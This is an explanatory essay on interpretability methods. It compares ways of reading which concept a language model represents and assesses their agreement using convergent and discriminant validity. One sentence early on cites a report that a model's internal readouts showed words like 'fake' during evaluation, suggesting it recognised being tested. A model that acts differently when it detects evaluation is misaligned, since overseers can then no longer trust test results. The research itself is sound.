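# Do different ways of reading a concept from a language model agree with one another and with its behaviour?

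## What the four readouts measure

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. To do this sensibly, it often has to infer something the text doesn't state. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, asked four models that handle both text and images which continent the biggest land animal lives on. All four answered "Africa" without writing the word "elephant". Each model seems to have represented the concept of an elephant internally before it answered. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want to identify such concepts reliably.

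A concept readout is a procedure that turns a model's outputs or internal states into a statement about which concept the model represents. The most obvious procedure is to ask the model to name the concept in one word. An experimenter can also offer a list of candidates, measure how probable the model makes the name at some point in a text, or copy an internal state into a second prompt and have the model describe it. The choice of readout matters when the result is used as evidence about the model. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in internal readouts while a model was being evaluated. A different readout might not have returned the same words.

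### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or shorter strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "spider" may be one token, while "silkworm" may take two. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using context from the input. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) explains that a hidden state in the usual kind of language model depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The position an experimenter chooses to read therefore determines how much of the text the hidden state can reflect.

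After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table of weights, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into next-token probabilities. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A readout can therefore use either the hidden states or the output, meaning the probabilities and the generated text.

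### Four readouts of one text

Take a short text as an illustration. An experimenter could use the prompts below as they stand; the outputs and probabilities are fictitious.

> The animal that spins webs had a busy night. By morning two flies hung between the fence posts.

For one-word identification, the experimenter adds "Which animal is this? Answer in one word." to the text, and the model generates "Spider". Neither the text nor the question names the animal, so the model has to supply the word from its whole vocabulary. Some answers are hard to score, because "tarantula" and "arachnid" are not the expected word but aren't plainly wrong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) addresses this in experiments where researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model what it detects. The grading instructions accept a synonym, a member of the same category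 or anything clearly related. Under that rule, a grader could accept "scorpion" for the web text, since scorpions are also arachnids. The instructions also require a separate record of whether the word "apple" literally appeared, which helps if the model tends to give one answer whatever the concept was.

For forced choice, the experimenter instead adds "Which animal is this: spider, silkworm, ant or scorpion? Answer with one word from the list." The output is "spider", which is trivial to score. But the list contains the word that the text withheld, so the model now has to recognise a name rather than produce one. The difficulty also depends on the other options. Silkworms also spin, and scorpions are close relatives of spiders, so both are useful alternatives. A correct answer would mean very little if the list were "spider, teapot, river, hammock". The order of the options can also matter.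 *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used a choice task in the opposite direction, where the model was given a name and chose one of four descriptions, and averaged the scores over four orderings.

A single overall score for forced choice can hide large differences between concepts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a model and asked it to pick the concept from a list. In the best of 24 prompting conditions, the model's answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

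Target log-probability requires no answer from the model. The experimenter adds "The name of this animal is the" and looks up how probable "spider" is as the continuation. If the name consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ and $c$ stands for all the text before it, the score is

$$\log P(\text{name} \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(t_k \mid c, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1}).$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the context and the earlier tokens of the name. If "spider" is a single token with probability 0.62, its score, in natural logarithms, is −0.48. If "silkworm" splits into "silk", with probability 0.03, and "worm", with probability 0.90 after "silk", the two logarithms are −3.51 and −0.11. The score is their sum, −3.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.027. Scoring only the first token would credit "silkworm" with probability that belongs to other continuations, such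 as "silk moth". Cárdenas Piepereit measured the effect of interventions on this kind of sum and kept the first-token figure only as a secondary measure.

A score can register a concept that ranks second or fifth, which a one-word answer would miss. However, the score applies only to a name at one point in one text. If the model is about to write "garden spider", the probability of "spider" directly after "the" will be low, even though the concept is right. Common names also tend to score higher than rare ones, though there are corrections for this.

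In patched decoding, the experimenter runs the model on the source prompt, here the two sentences about the web-spinning animal, and saves the hidden state at the token "webs" in, say, layer 15. The experimenter then runs the model on a second text, called the decoding prompt. *Patchscopes*, a blog post introducing the method (Caciularu and Ghandeharioun, 2024), uses "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". The words are arbitrary examples of a repetition pattern, which should lead the model to repeat whatever stands in place of the question mark. While the model processes this prompt, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at "?" in layer 15 with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. In the illustration, the model then generates "spider". With a state from the first or second layer, it might well generate "webs", because the earliest hidden states hold little beyond the identity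 of their own token.

The full paper, by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gives the operation in general form:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{\ell}\right).$$

On the right, $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the source prompt. The left side is the state it replaces, at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the decoding prompt ("target prompt" in the paper). The function $f$ can translate between the coordinates of two layers or two models; in the simplest case, it leaves the vector unchanged. An experimenter must choose the decoding prompt, the position and layer in it, the function $f$, and the decoding model, which need not be the model under study.

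These choices affect the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also use a decoding prompt meant to elicit a description. It begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with an "x", where the saved state goes. Given the state from "webs", the model might continue with "Arachnid that traps insects", which correctly describes the concept without naming it. It might instead describe the letter "x" as a placeholder. This can happen when the patch goes into a later layer, because the layers below it still represent the original "x" and later tokens can use that information.

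After the patch, the model has no access to the source text, so it cannot get "spider" by going back to the sentence about webs. The remaining layers can still add information, though. If the state at "webs" encoded only "animal that makes webs", the later layers might produce "spider" from that. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the further computation can decode the information from the state, not that the state stores all of it.

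The position of the readout also matters. The state at "webs" can't contain anything about the two flies, because they come later in the text, whereas the other three readouts come after both sentences and can reflect both. Reading the state at the final word, "posts", would include the evidence about the flies, but might return something about fences.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The result, $\text{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method works well near the end of the network and poorly near the beginning, where the hidden states are not yet in the format the output layer was trained on.

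### A question that depends on the concept

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) cautions that a concept researchers can read from an intermediate state may play no part in what the model computes afterwards. The experimenter therefore asks a downstream question, whose correct answer depends on the concept but is not the concept's name. After the web text, the experimenter adds "How many legs does it have? Answer with a number." and the model generates "8".

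*Verbalizable Representations* reports a real experiment very close to this one. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and read the intermediate layers with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for the change of format between layers. They found "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then replaced the component of the hidden states that stands for "spider" with the one that stands for "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the component the lens labels "spider" has a causal role in the answer. The answer "8" alone would have been much weaker evidence that the model used the concept of a spider, since a model could have learned to connect webs directly with the number eight.

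The leg question separates a spider from an ant but not from a scorpion, which also has eight legs. If the researchers had replaced "spider" with "scorpion", a successful exchange would have looked the same as a failed one. In the forced-choice list, two of the four candidates have eight legs (the spider and the scorpion) and two have six (the ant and the silkworm, not counting the silkworm's fleshy prolegs). If all four are equally likely beforehand, identifying one takes two bits of information, and the number of legs provides one.

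If patched decoding returned "scorpion" and one-word identification returned "spider", the answer "8" would not show which was right, because both animals have eight legs. Asking, for instance, whether the animal has a sting at the end of its tail would distinguish them. How good a downstream test is depends on which mistakes the experimenter wants to rule out, so the experimenter has to decide that before asking the model the question.

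### Where a readout looks and what form its answer takes

The readouts differ both in where they read the concept and in the form of the answer. They read it from either the model's output or a hidden state, and the answer is a freely chosen name, a choice from a list or a score for a given name. This gives six possible combinations.

| Place of reading | Free naming | Choice from a list | Score for a given name |
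|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | One-word identification | Forced choice | Target log-probability |
| Hidden state | Patched decoding | Patched decoding, with candidates ranked | Logit lens probability of the name |

Three of the four readouts belong in the upper row. One-word identification and patched decoding differ in place but have roughly the same form. Forced choice and patched decoding differ in both. So if forced choice yields "spider" and patched decoding yields "webs", the experimenter cannot tell from this pair whether the list of options supplied the word or the hidden state lacked it.

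Experiments in the less common cells help separate the two. Cárdenas Piepereit took hidden states that three small models had formed from descriptions of 200 objects, inserted them at the "?" of a decoding prompt, and ranked the first token of the correct name against the first tokens of ten other names. The models no longer had to produce the name unaided, but the ranking stayed near chance, even though a measure of similarity between hidden states found information about the name. The demands of free naming therefore cannot explain the failure. The decoding step is a more likely cause, at least in models of this size.

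*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a much larger gap. When asked to sort medical claims into four grades of evidence, the models reached a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A linear estimator that took the models' hidden states as input reached 47.1%. Both methods produce one of the four grades, but one uses the model's answer and the other uses its hidden states. Researchers also have to fit the estimator to labelled examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

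Braun and colleagues instead kept the place constant and varied the form. They wrote sixteen questions like the one about the biggest land animal, kept those that a model answered correctly, and took the hidden state at the last word of the description ("animal", in that case). In all five models tested, when the model's own image generator drew a picture from this state, the picture showed the unnamed object for at least two thirds of the questions. The logit lens and two related methods, applied to the same states, placed the object's name among the ten most likely words for at most four questions per model. So a word list without "elephant" is poor evidence that the hidden state has nothing to do with elephants. However, drawing a picture puts the state through many more steps of computation, and as with patched decoding, some of the information about the elephant may have come from those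 steps.

### Convergent validity and the three disputed questions

Psychologists who construct tests face a similar problem, since they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly and have to rely on several imperfect measures. They use the term convergent validity for the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. For the web text, convergent validity is the degree to which the one-word answer, the choice from the list, the log-probability and the patched output all indicate a spider. Cárdenas Piepereit built a requirement of this kind into the study. A claim that a hidden state contains information about a name needed support both from a method that reads the state and from an intervention that moves the state into another prompt and changes the output. The similarity measure and the intervention together met this requirement without the patched decoding.

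Researchers dispute how much such agreement is worth, and the dispute depends on three questions. One is how far the readouts agree. Researchers can best measure this with known concepts, which they fix in advance so that they can score every readout against the same answer.

Another question is what causes a disagreement. The prompt may be at fault, as when a list gives the answer away or a placeholder affects the output. Or the model may not have formed the concept at the point where it is read. Some cases are hard to attribute to either the prompt or the model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points to evidence that familiar associations can override the information in a patched state, so that the output reflects those associations more than the text the state came from.

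The four readouts can agree with one another and with the model's downstream answer and still all be wrong. Webspinners, an order of small insects, live in silk tunnels they make themselves and have six legs. If the two sentences had come from a text about a webspinner, a model with a strong tendency to follow "webs" with "spider" could return "spider" in all four readouts and then answer the leg question with "8" instead of "6".

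## The case for trusting agreement between methods

One view is that agreement between readouts is the best available evidence that they are correct, provided they work in different ways. Agreement isn't proof, since all four readouts can return "spider" for a text about a webspinner, which is an insect. The argument for this view comes from psychological testing where, as with a model's concepts, researchers can check a measure only against other imperfect measures, so they have to learn what they can from how the measures relate to one another.

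### Validating a test without a criterion

The simplest way to validate a test is to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome that matters for its own sake. An employer who tests applicants with a block puzzle only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no adequate criterion. These tests are meant to measure a construct, an attribute such as anxiety or hostility that psychologists postulate to explain behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct.

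In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychologist suspects that people who count the dots in a test figure have "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that if several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, they share a common factor, and there is no reason to treat the ratings as the standard for the rest.

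Researchers who compare concept readouts could make the same mistake with one-word identification, which seems a natural criterion because the model itself produces the word. The word also depends on how the experimenter phrased the question and on which names are common, so a patched output that differs from it is not necessarily wrong.

A hypothetical anxiety test shows how evidence can build up without a definitive measure to check the test against. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anxiety would explain this, but so would academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible,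 which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these figures would be convincing alone, so the case for the test rests on the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations where a theory of anxiety predicts none.

A measure can even become more trustworthy than the one that first supported it. The first reason to trust the mercury thermometer was that it roughly matched how hot things felt. It then gave much more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material, and physicists stopped treating touch as the standard. Patched decoding could similarly gain trust by matching one-word answers and later help to correct them.

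### Why the methods should be unlike

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods, and validity as agreement between attempts by very different methods, with a continuum between the two. Comparing a model's answers to "Which animal is this?" and "What animal does the text describe?" is close to a test of reliability. Comparing an answer with a patched output is closer to a test of validity, because the two methods share fewer possible faults.

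*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) shows how similar two apparently separate methods can be. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a German word. They copied the hidden state at the last token into a second prompt, which asked for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. When they copied the state at layers 0 to 11, the model still translated the second prompt's word into Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it translated that word into Italian, and from layer 16 on it produced the first prompt's word in Italian. The researchers concluded that the state carries the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. They then checked the later part of this result with Patchscopes, and could again decode the first prompt's concept from layer 16.

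This agreement makes it less likely that the result depended on the wording of one translation prompt. However, both methods copy a hidden state into another prompt and process it with the same model's remaining layers. Anything those layers add could appear in both results, so the check is closer to the reliability end of the continuum.

Another experiment in the same study provides stronger support. If the model stored a separate concept for each language, averaging the states for one word across several languages should make the word harder to translate. Dumas and colleagues inserted such averages and found that the model translated the word better than it did with states from a single language. This is also patching, but it tests a different consequence of the claim that the model shares concepts across languages.

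### Two concepts and two readouts

Every test score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske call the variation in scores that comes from the procedure "method variance", and it can be very large. In one animal study they discuss, rats' hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. Each measure correlated about as strongly with a repetition of itself (0.83 and 0.92), so the wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst.

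A researcher who measures one trait by one method cannot tell how much of the result comes from the trait and how much from the method. The multitrait-multimethod matrix therefore contains the correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. For language models, concepts replace the traits, readouts replace the methods, and texts replace the people tested.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 short texts that never name a spider or winter. Fifty imply only a spider, 50 imply only winter, 50 imply both, and 50 imply neither. The researcher scores each text for both concepts using two methods, which gives four scores per text. For target log-probability, the researcher adds "The name of this animal is the" to the text and measures the log-probability of "spider", then adds "The season is" to the original text and measures the log-probability of "winter". For patched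 decoding, the score is the share of 20 sampled outputs that mention the concept. The correlations below are invented.

| | Log-probability, spider | Log-probability, winter | Patched decoding, spider | Patched decoding, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, spider | (0.82) | | | |
| Log-probability, winter | 0.16 | (0.78) | | |
| Patched decoding, spider | **0.42** | 0.05 | (0.70) | |
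| Patched decoding, winter | 0.06 | **0.38** | 0.49 | (0.68) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each score's correlation with a repetition of itself. The bold figures are correlations between the two readouts of the same concept. They are clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity.

Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different concepts are uncorrelated. The bold figures (0.42 and 0.38) should at least exceed the correlations between different concepts measured by different readouts (0.05 and 0.06), and they do. Campbell and Fiske add the stricter requirement that a score correlate more with another readout's score for the same concept than with the same readout's score for a different concept. The log-probabilities meet this requirement, since their spider and winter scores correlate at only 0.16, but patched decoding does not, where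 the correlation is 0.49.

The researcher made the two concepts independent across the texts, so the 0.49 cannot reflect a real connection between spiders and winter. Some patches may fail altogether, so that the model describes the placeholder in the decoding prompt and mentions neither concept, which lowers both scores for the same text. The gap between 0.49 and the 0.05 or 0.06 found across readouts indicates the size of the method variance. For the log-probabilities, the gap is only about 0.1. Campbell and Fiske also want the pattern of correlations among the traits to be the same for every method, but testing this requires at least three concepts.

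Without the second readout, the researcher might have taken the 0.49 as a finding about how the model links the two concepts. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case in which people's attitudes towards their father and their boss, measured by interview, correlated at 0.64. This seemed to support the idea of a general attitude to authority, but the evidence for it disappeared when the researchers added a checklist of descriptive traits as a second method.

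If two readouts share a source of error, such as a misleading text, all four correlations between them can rise. The bold figures may still stand out from the other two, but the researcher can no longer rely on their absolute size, because the shared error may have inflated it.

The choice of concepts also limits what the matrix can establish. Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but a test of discrimination covers only the alternatives the researcher included. Separating "spider" from "winter" is easy, and a readout that does so might still confuse spiders with scorpions.

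### How much agreement to expect

When readouts return names instead of scores, researchers can count how often the names match. Suppose two readouts choose among four animals. Each is right on 70% of the texts, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong animals. Both are right on 49% of the texts (0.7 × 0.7). Both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and in a third of those cases they choose the same wrong animal. The total agreement is

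$$0.49 + \frac{0.09}{3} = 0.52.$$

An agreement of 52% is exactly what two independent readouts should produce here if each is right 70% of the time, even though it sounds low. Much higher agreement at this accuracy would suggest that they make the same mistakes. When the two readouts agree, they are right in 49 cases out of 52, or 94% of the time. This is the simplest argument for trusting agreement, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If both readouts favour "spider" for any text that mentions webs, they share a source of error and the 94% no longer holds.

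High agreement can mean less than it seems to. Suppose two readouts choose between "spider" and "ant" for 100 texts. Both return "spider" for 65 texts and both return "ant" for 15, so they agree on 80%. But the first returns "spider" for 70 texts in total and the second for 80. If they distributed these answers at random, they would still agree on 62% of the texts (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

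$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = 0.47.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each of the four animals is the answer equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so 52% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. The two results are therefore much closer in kappa than in raw agreement, where they are 52% and 80%. Kappa does not show why both readouts return "spider" so often. They may share a prior, or most of the texts may be about spiders. Using equal numbers of texts for each animal rules out the second possibility.

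For readouts that return scores, random error limits the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a readout's scores that is not random error. If the random errors of two readouts are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the correlation between their error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect underlying correlation would appear as

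$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55.$$

An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to an underlying one of about 0.73. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities could easily conclude that the two readouts measure different things. In the invented matrix, the limit for "spider" is about 0.76, so random error accounts for only part of the gap between 0.42 and 1.

Researchers therefore have to repeat each readout before comparing it with another. Repeating an identical prompt is of little use if the model always picks the most probable token, because the output is the same every time. They need to paraphrase the question or, for patched decoding, use a different decoding prompt of the same kind.

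### The matrix applied to explanations of models

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the matrix to methods that extract concepts from a model's hidden states. The two traits were the concepts' faithfulness and readability. Faithfulness is how much the model's output changes when researchers alter the concept in the hidden state. Readability is how easily a person can see what the words associated with the concept have in common. The researchers sampled 100 concepts from each of two extraction methods, mainly using a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

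The study first tested each measure's reliability, requiring a value of at least 0.9 both across repeated runs and across subsets of the data. Four measures failed. One of them used a large language model to write an explanation of each concept and then predict from it where the concept would be active. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of how readable each concept was from its input words, close to the 0.56 of the best automatic measure. Agreement with people's ratings alone would have given no reason to reject it.

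Among the remaining measures, those of faithfulness correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, but with those of readability at only 0.0 to 0.3. The matrix should show this pattern if the two properties are distinct. But the correlations were higher between faithfulness measures that altered the concept in the same way or computed the change in output in the same way, so some of the agreement probably came from the shared procedure. The study is good evidence that the matrix can expose such problems in interpretability research. It is not direct evidence about the four concept readouts, because Li and colleagues compared ways of grading concepts, not ways of identifying them.

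### When the measures disagree

The main objection is that low agreement does not show which measure is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl concede that the fault may lie in either test or in the definition of the construct. In the example with four animals, the two readouts disagree on 48 texts in 100. On 42 of these, exactly one readout is right, and each is right equally often. On the other 6, both are wrong. A researcher who wants to know which animal the model represented in one of these texts therefore has two answers and no reason to prefer either.

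High agreement between untested measures does not show that they are all valid. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) compared three measures of how far a model's hidden states differ when researchers repeat its training with other random seeds. The measures correlated at more than 0.77, but one of them, SVCCA, did poorly in the study's other tests of validity. Du and Nguyen also point out that low correlations would have been ambiguous, because one measure could have been invalid or the measures could have captured different aspects of instability.

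Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for a failure to converge: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The third may apply to concepts. Li and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.15 between readability judged from a concept's input words and readability judged from its output words, which suggests that "readability" covers two properties. Similarly, "the concept the model represents" may not be one thing if the hidden state at "webs" and the final answer reflect different stages of the computation.

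The reply is that researchers can use a disagreement to see where to look, and further evidence to decide between the explanations. Cronbach and Meehl advise revising whichever part of the account has the least independent support, then testing the revision on new data. For example, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares four metrics of how much a language model shares its internal representations across languages, using 21 models from five families.

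Two of the metrics disagreed about XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model. One metric fits a statistical cluster to each language and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. XGLM scored 0.03 on this metric, the same as OPT-6.7B, whose training data were mostly English. The other metric, interlingual local overlap (ILO), checks whether the nearest neighbours of a token's hidden state come from other languages. On ILO, XGLM scored 0.44 and OPT scored 0.15. We cannot tell from these scores alone whether XGLM shares representations across languages.

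Holmström and colleagues then examined the cluster metric, which keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the hidden states before it compares languages. In every high-scoring model, only two directions remained at the layer with the highest score. They also trained classifiers to identify a token's language. At the high-scoring layers, the classifiers did no better than chance on the directions the metric kept, but were 96% to 99% accurate on those it discarded. The high scores therefore came from comparing languages in a space that lacked the information about language. XGLM's variation was spread over thousands of directions, so there was no compact space in which to fit the clusters, and its score stayed near zero.

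They also compared the metrics with behaviour by training each model on tasks in English and testing it on the same tasks in other languages. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.55, much closer to the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B (0.60) than to OPT-6.7B (0.41). Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.90 for ILO and 0.52 for the cluster metric. For the other two metrics it was 0.84 and 0.14, although both used the same sentence representations, so metrics computed from the same input can still disagree.

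The evidence against the cluster metric is strong, because the classifier result does not depend on the behavioural scores. The evidence for ILO is weaker. The 21 models come from only five families, and ILO may predict performance across languages partly because both depend on how closely the languages mix in the hidden states. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the metric that passed their checks, but do not call it a validated measure.

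Holmström and colleagues used the behavioural test as one more imperfect measure of sharing, although a critic could say that it decided the question and that researchers should have started with it. Performance in other languages also depends on the format of the task, the vocabulary that the languages share and how much of each language the model saw in training, so they didn't treat the test as the truth about sharing. Cronbach and Meehl would have treated the psychiatrist's ratings the same way.

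## The case for measuring probabilities instead of asking

Some researchers object that comparing readouts for agreement starts by treating them all as equally good. To answer "Which animal is this?", a model needs the concept of a spider, but it also has to interpret the question, keep to the one-word format and report the result. A wrong answer could mean that it lacks the concept or that it failed at one of these other steps. Assigning a probability to "spider" in ordinary text requires less, because developers first trained the model to predict the next token. On this view, a model that gives "spider" a high probability but fails to name it when asked probably has the concept.

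### From direct measurement to explicit question

The best-known evidence comes from Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They studied knowledge of language, not hidden concepts, but faced the same choice between measuring and asking. For example, a researcher can give a model the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also put the sentence inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two words' probabilities there. Hu and Levy call this second task a metalinguistic judgement, because the model has to judge a piece of language. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

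They tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (trained weights), and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models performed four tasks:

- **Word prediction:** predict the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news texts.
- **Word comparison:** choose the more plausible ending in 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
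- **Sentence judgement:** judge separately the two sentences of a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".
- **Sentence comparison:** choose the better sentence when both appear in the same prompt.

The last two tasks used the same 735 pairs. For each task, Hu and Levy wrote a series of prompts that were progressively less like direct measurement. In one word-prediction item, the direct prompt was "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and they measured the probability of "wings". For the simple question, they put "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" before the same words. For the instruction, they told the model that it was a helpful writing assistant and then made the same request. In both cases, "wings" still came straight after "large". For the complex question, they gave the unfinished sentence first, then asked for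 the best next word and ended with "Answer:", so the question came between the sentence and "wings".

The direct measurement nearly always gave the best performance, with a few exceptions. For example, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best with the instruction, and the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on word comparison with the complex question. In a small test in Mandarin, one GPT-3.5 model compared sentences with an accuracy of 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 with the questions. Hu and Levy suggest that, although the questions add a demand, their extra Chinese text may have given useful context to a model that OpenAI had optimised for English.

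They also measured consistency. For each pair of words or sentences, they took the difference between the two log-probabilities under the direct method and correlated it with the corresponding difference under each question. For word prediction, they correlated the log-probabilities of the correct word. The averages across models and datasets were:

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
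|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The answers followed the direct measurement closely only when the task was almost the same as predicting a word. These averages also hide large differences between models. On sentence comparison, the correlations were between −0.23 and −0.32 for the smallest Flan-T5 and between 0.45 and 0.49 for the next size up. Random error in the scores would also lower the correlations, so they don't reflect only the difference between the two abilities.

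In word prediction, the direct measurement is correct by definition, because the model's next-word probabilities are its prediction. For a concept, the probability of "spider" is only evidence about what the model represents, and the cue "The name of this animal is the" makes the measurement a little like asking a question.

Hu and Levy conclude only that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic question does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. They also discuss an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time or resources would not help it recover from an error. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities may contain information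 that it cannot use when it answers a question. They note that models sometimes correct their errors when the prompt contains worked examples or when they can reason in writing first. This is reasonable support for their reply, although a model could also have learned something new from the examples.

### Task demands in smaller models

Developmental psychologists have long argued about a similar problem. Infants aged six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the name. A test that required speech would miss this knowledge. Psychologists call extra requirements, such as speech in this case, "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would reduce performance more in weaker models, as they do in younger children.

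Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. One set of experiments compared production, where the model generated an answer, with what Hu and Frank call forced choice. In forced choice, they compared the probabilities the model gave to candidate answers after the problem, without showing it a list of options. The contrast is therefore close to the one between one-word identification and target log-probability.

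Some of the problems were number puzzles, and others had a tempting wrong answer. In one problem with a tempting answer, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind more easily. Other experiments compared direct probabilities with metalinguistic questions, using the last words of short passages and pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

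Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. If a model scored 90% with the less demanding method and 70% with the more demanding one, the gap would be 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35. For predicting the last word, they used the difference in log-probability instead. In all four kinds of task, the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for number puzzles (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the problems with a tempting answer, where larger models strongly preferred the wrong one. The gap also stayed fairly constant across model sizes in the Pythia family.

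They then followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the less demanding method detected the ability earlier in training. If the same holds for hidden concepts, failing to name the spider is little evidence that a small model lacks the concept, but stronger evidence for a large one.

But choosing between candidates is sometimes harder than producing an answer. Hu and Frank cite an earlier comparison in which models often did better when producing an answer, and suggest this was because the wrong options were unusually difficult.

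### Whether the gap persists in stronger models

Both studies tested models that are now old, and a gap that shrinks with size could close or reverse. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025) found that it often reversed when they tested six larger models on 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The conventional method, which compares the total log-probabilities of the two sentences, was 77.1% to 82.5% accurate. Asking about each sentence separately and choosing the one with the higher probability of "Yes" was more accurate for five of the six models. With Qwen2, it reached 89.0%, against 80.4% for the conventional method.

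Training a model to follow instructions seems to make asking work better in some cases. Asking scored 73.6% with the base version of Llama 3 70B and 88.9% with the version trained to follow instructions, while the conventional method's score fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. The two other model pairs showed no such jump. Part of the improvement over Hu and Levy's results may also come from the scoring. In their sentence-judgement task, a model had to favour "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one. Ide and colleagues only required a higher probability of "Yes" for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a model that favoured "Yes" for both could still score well.

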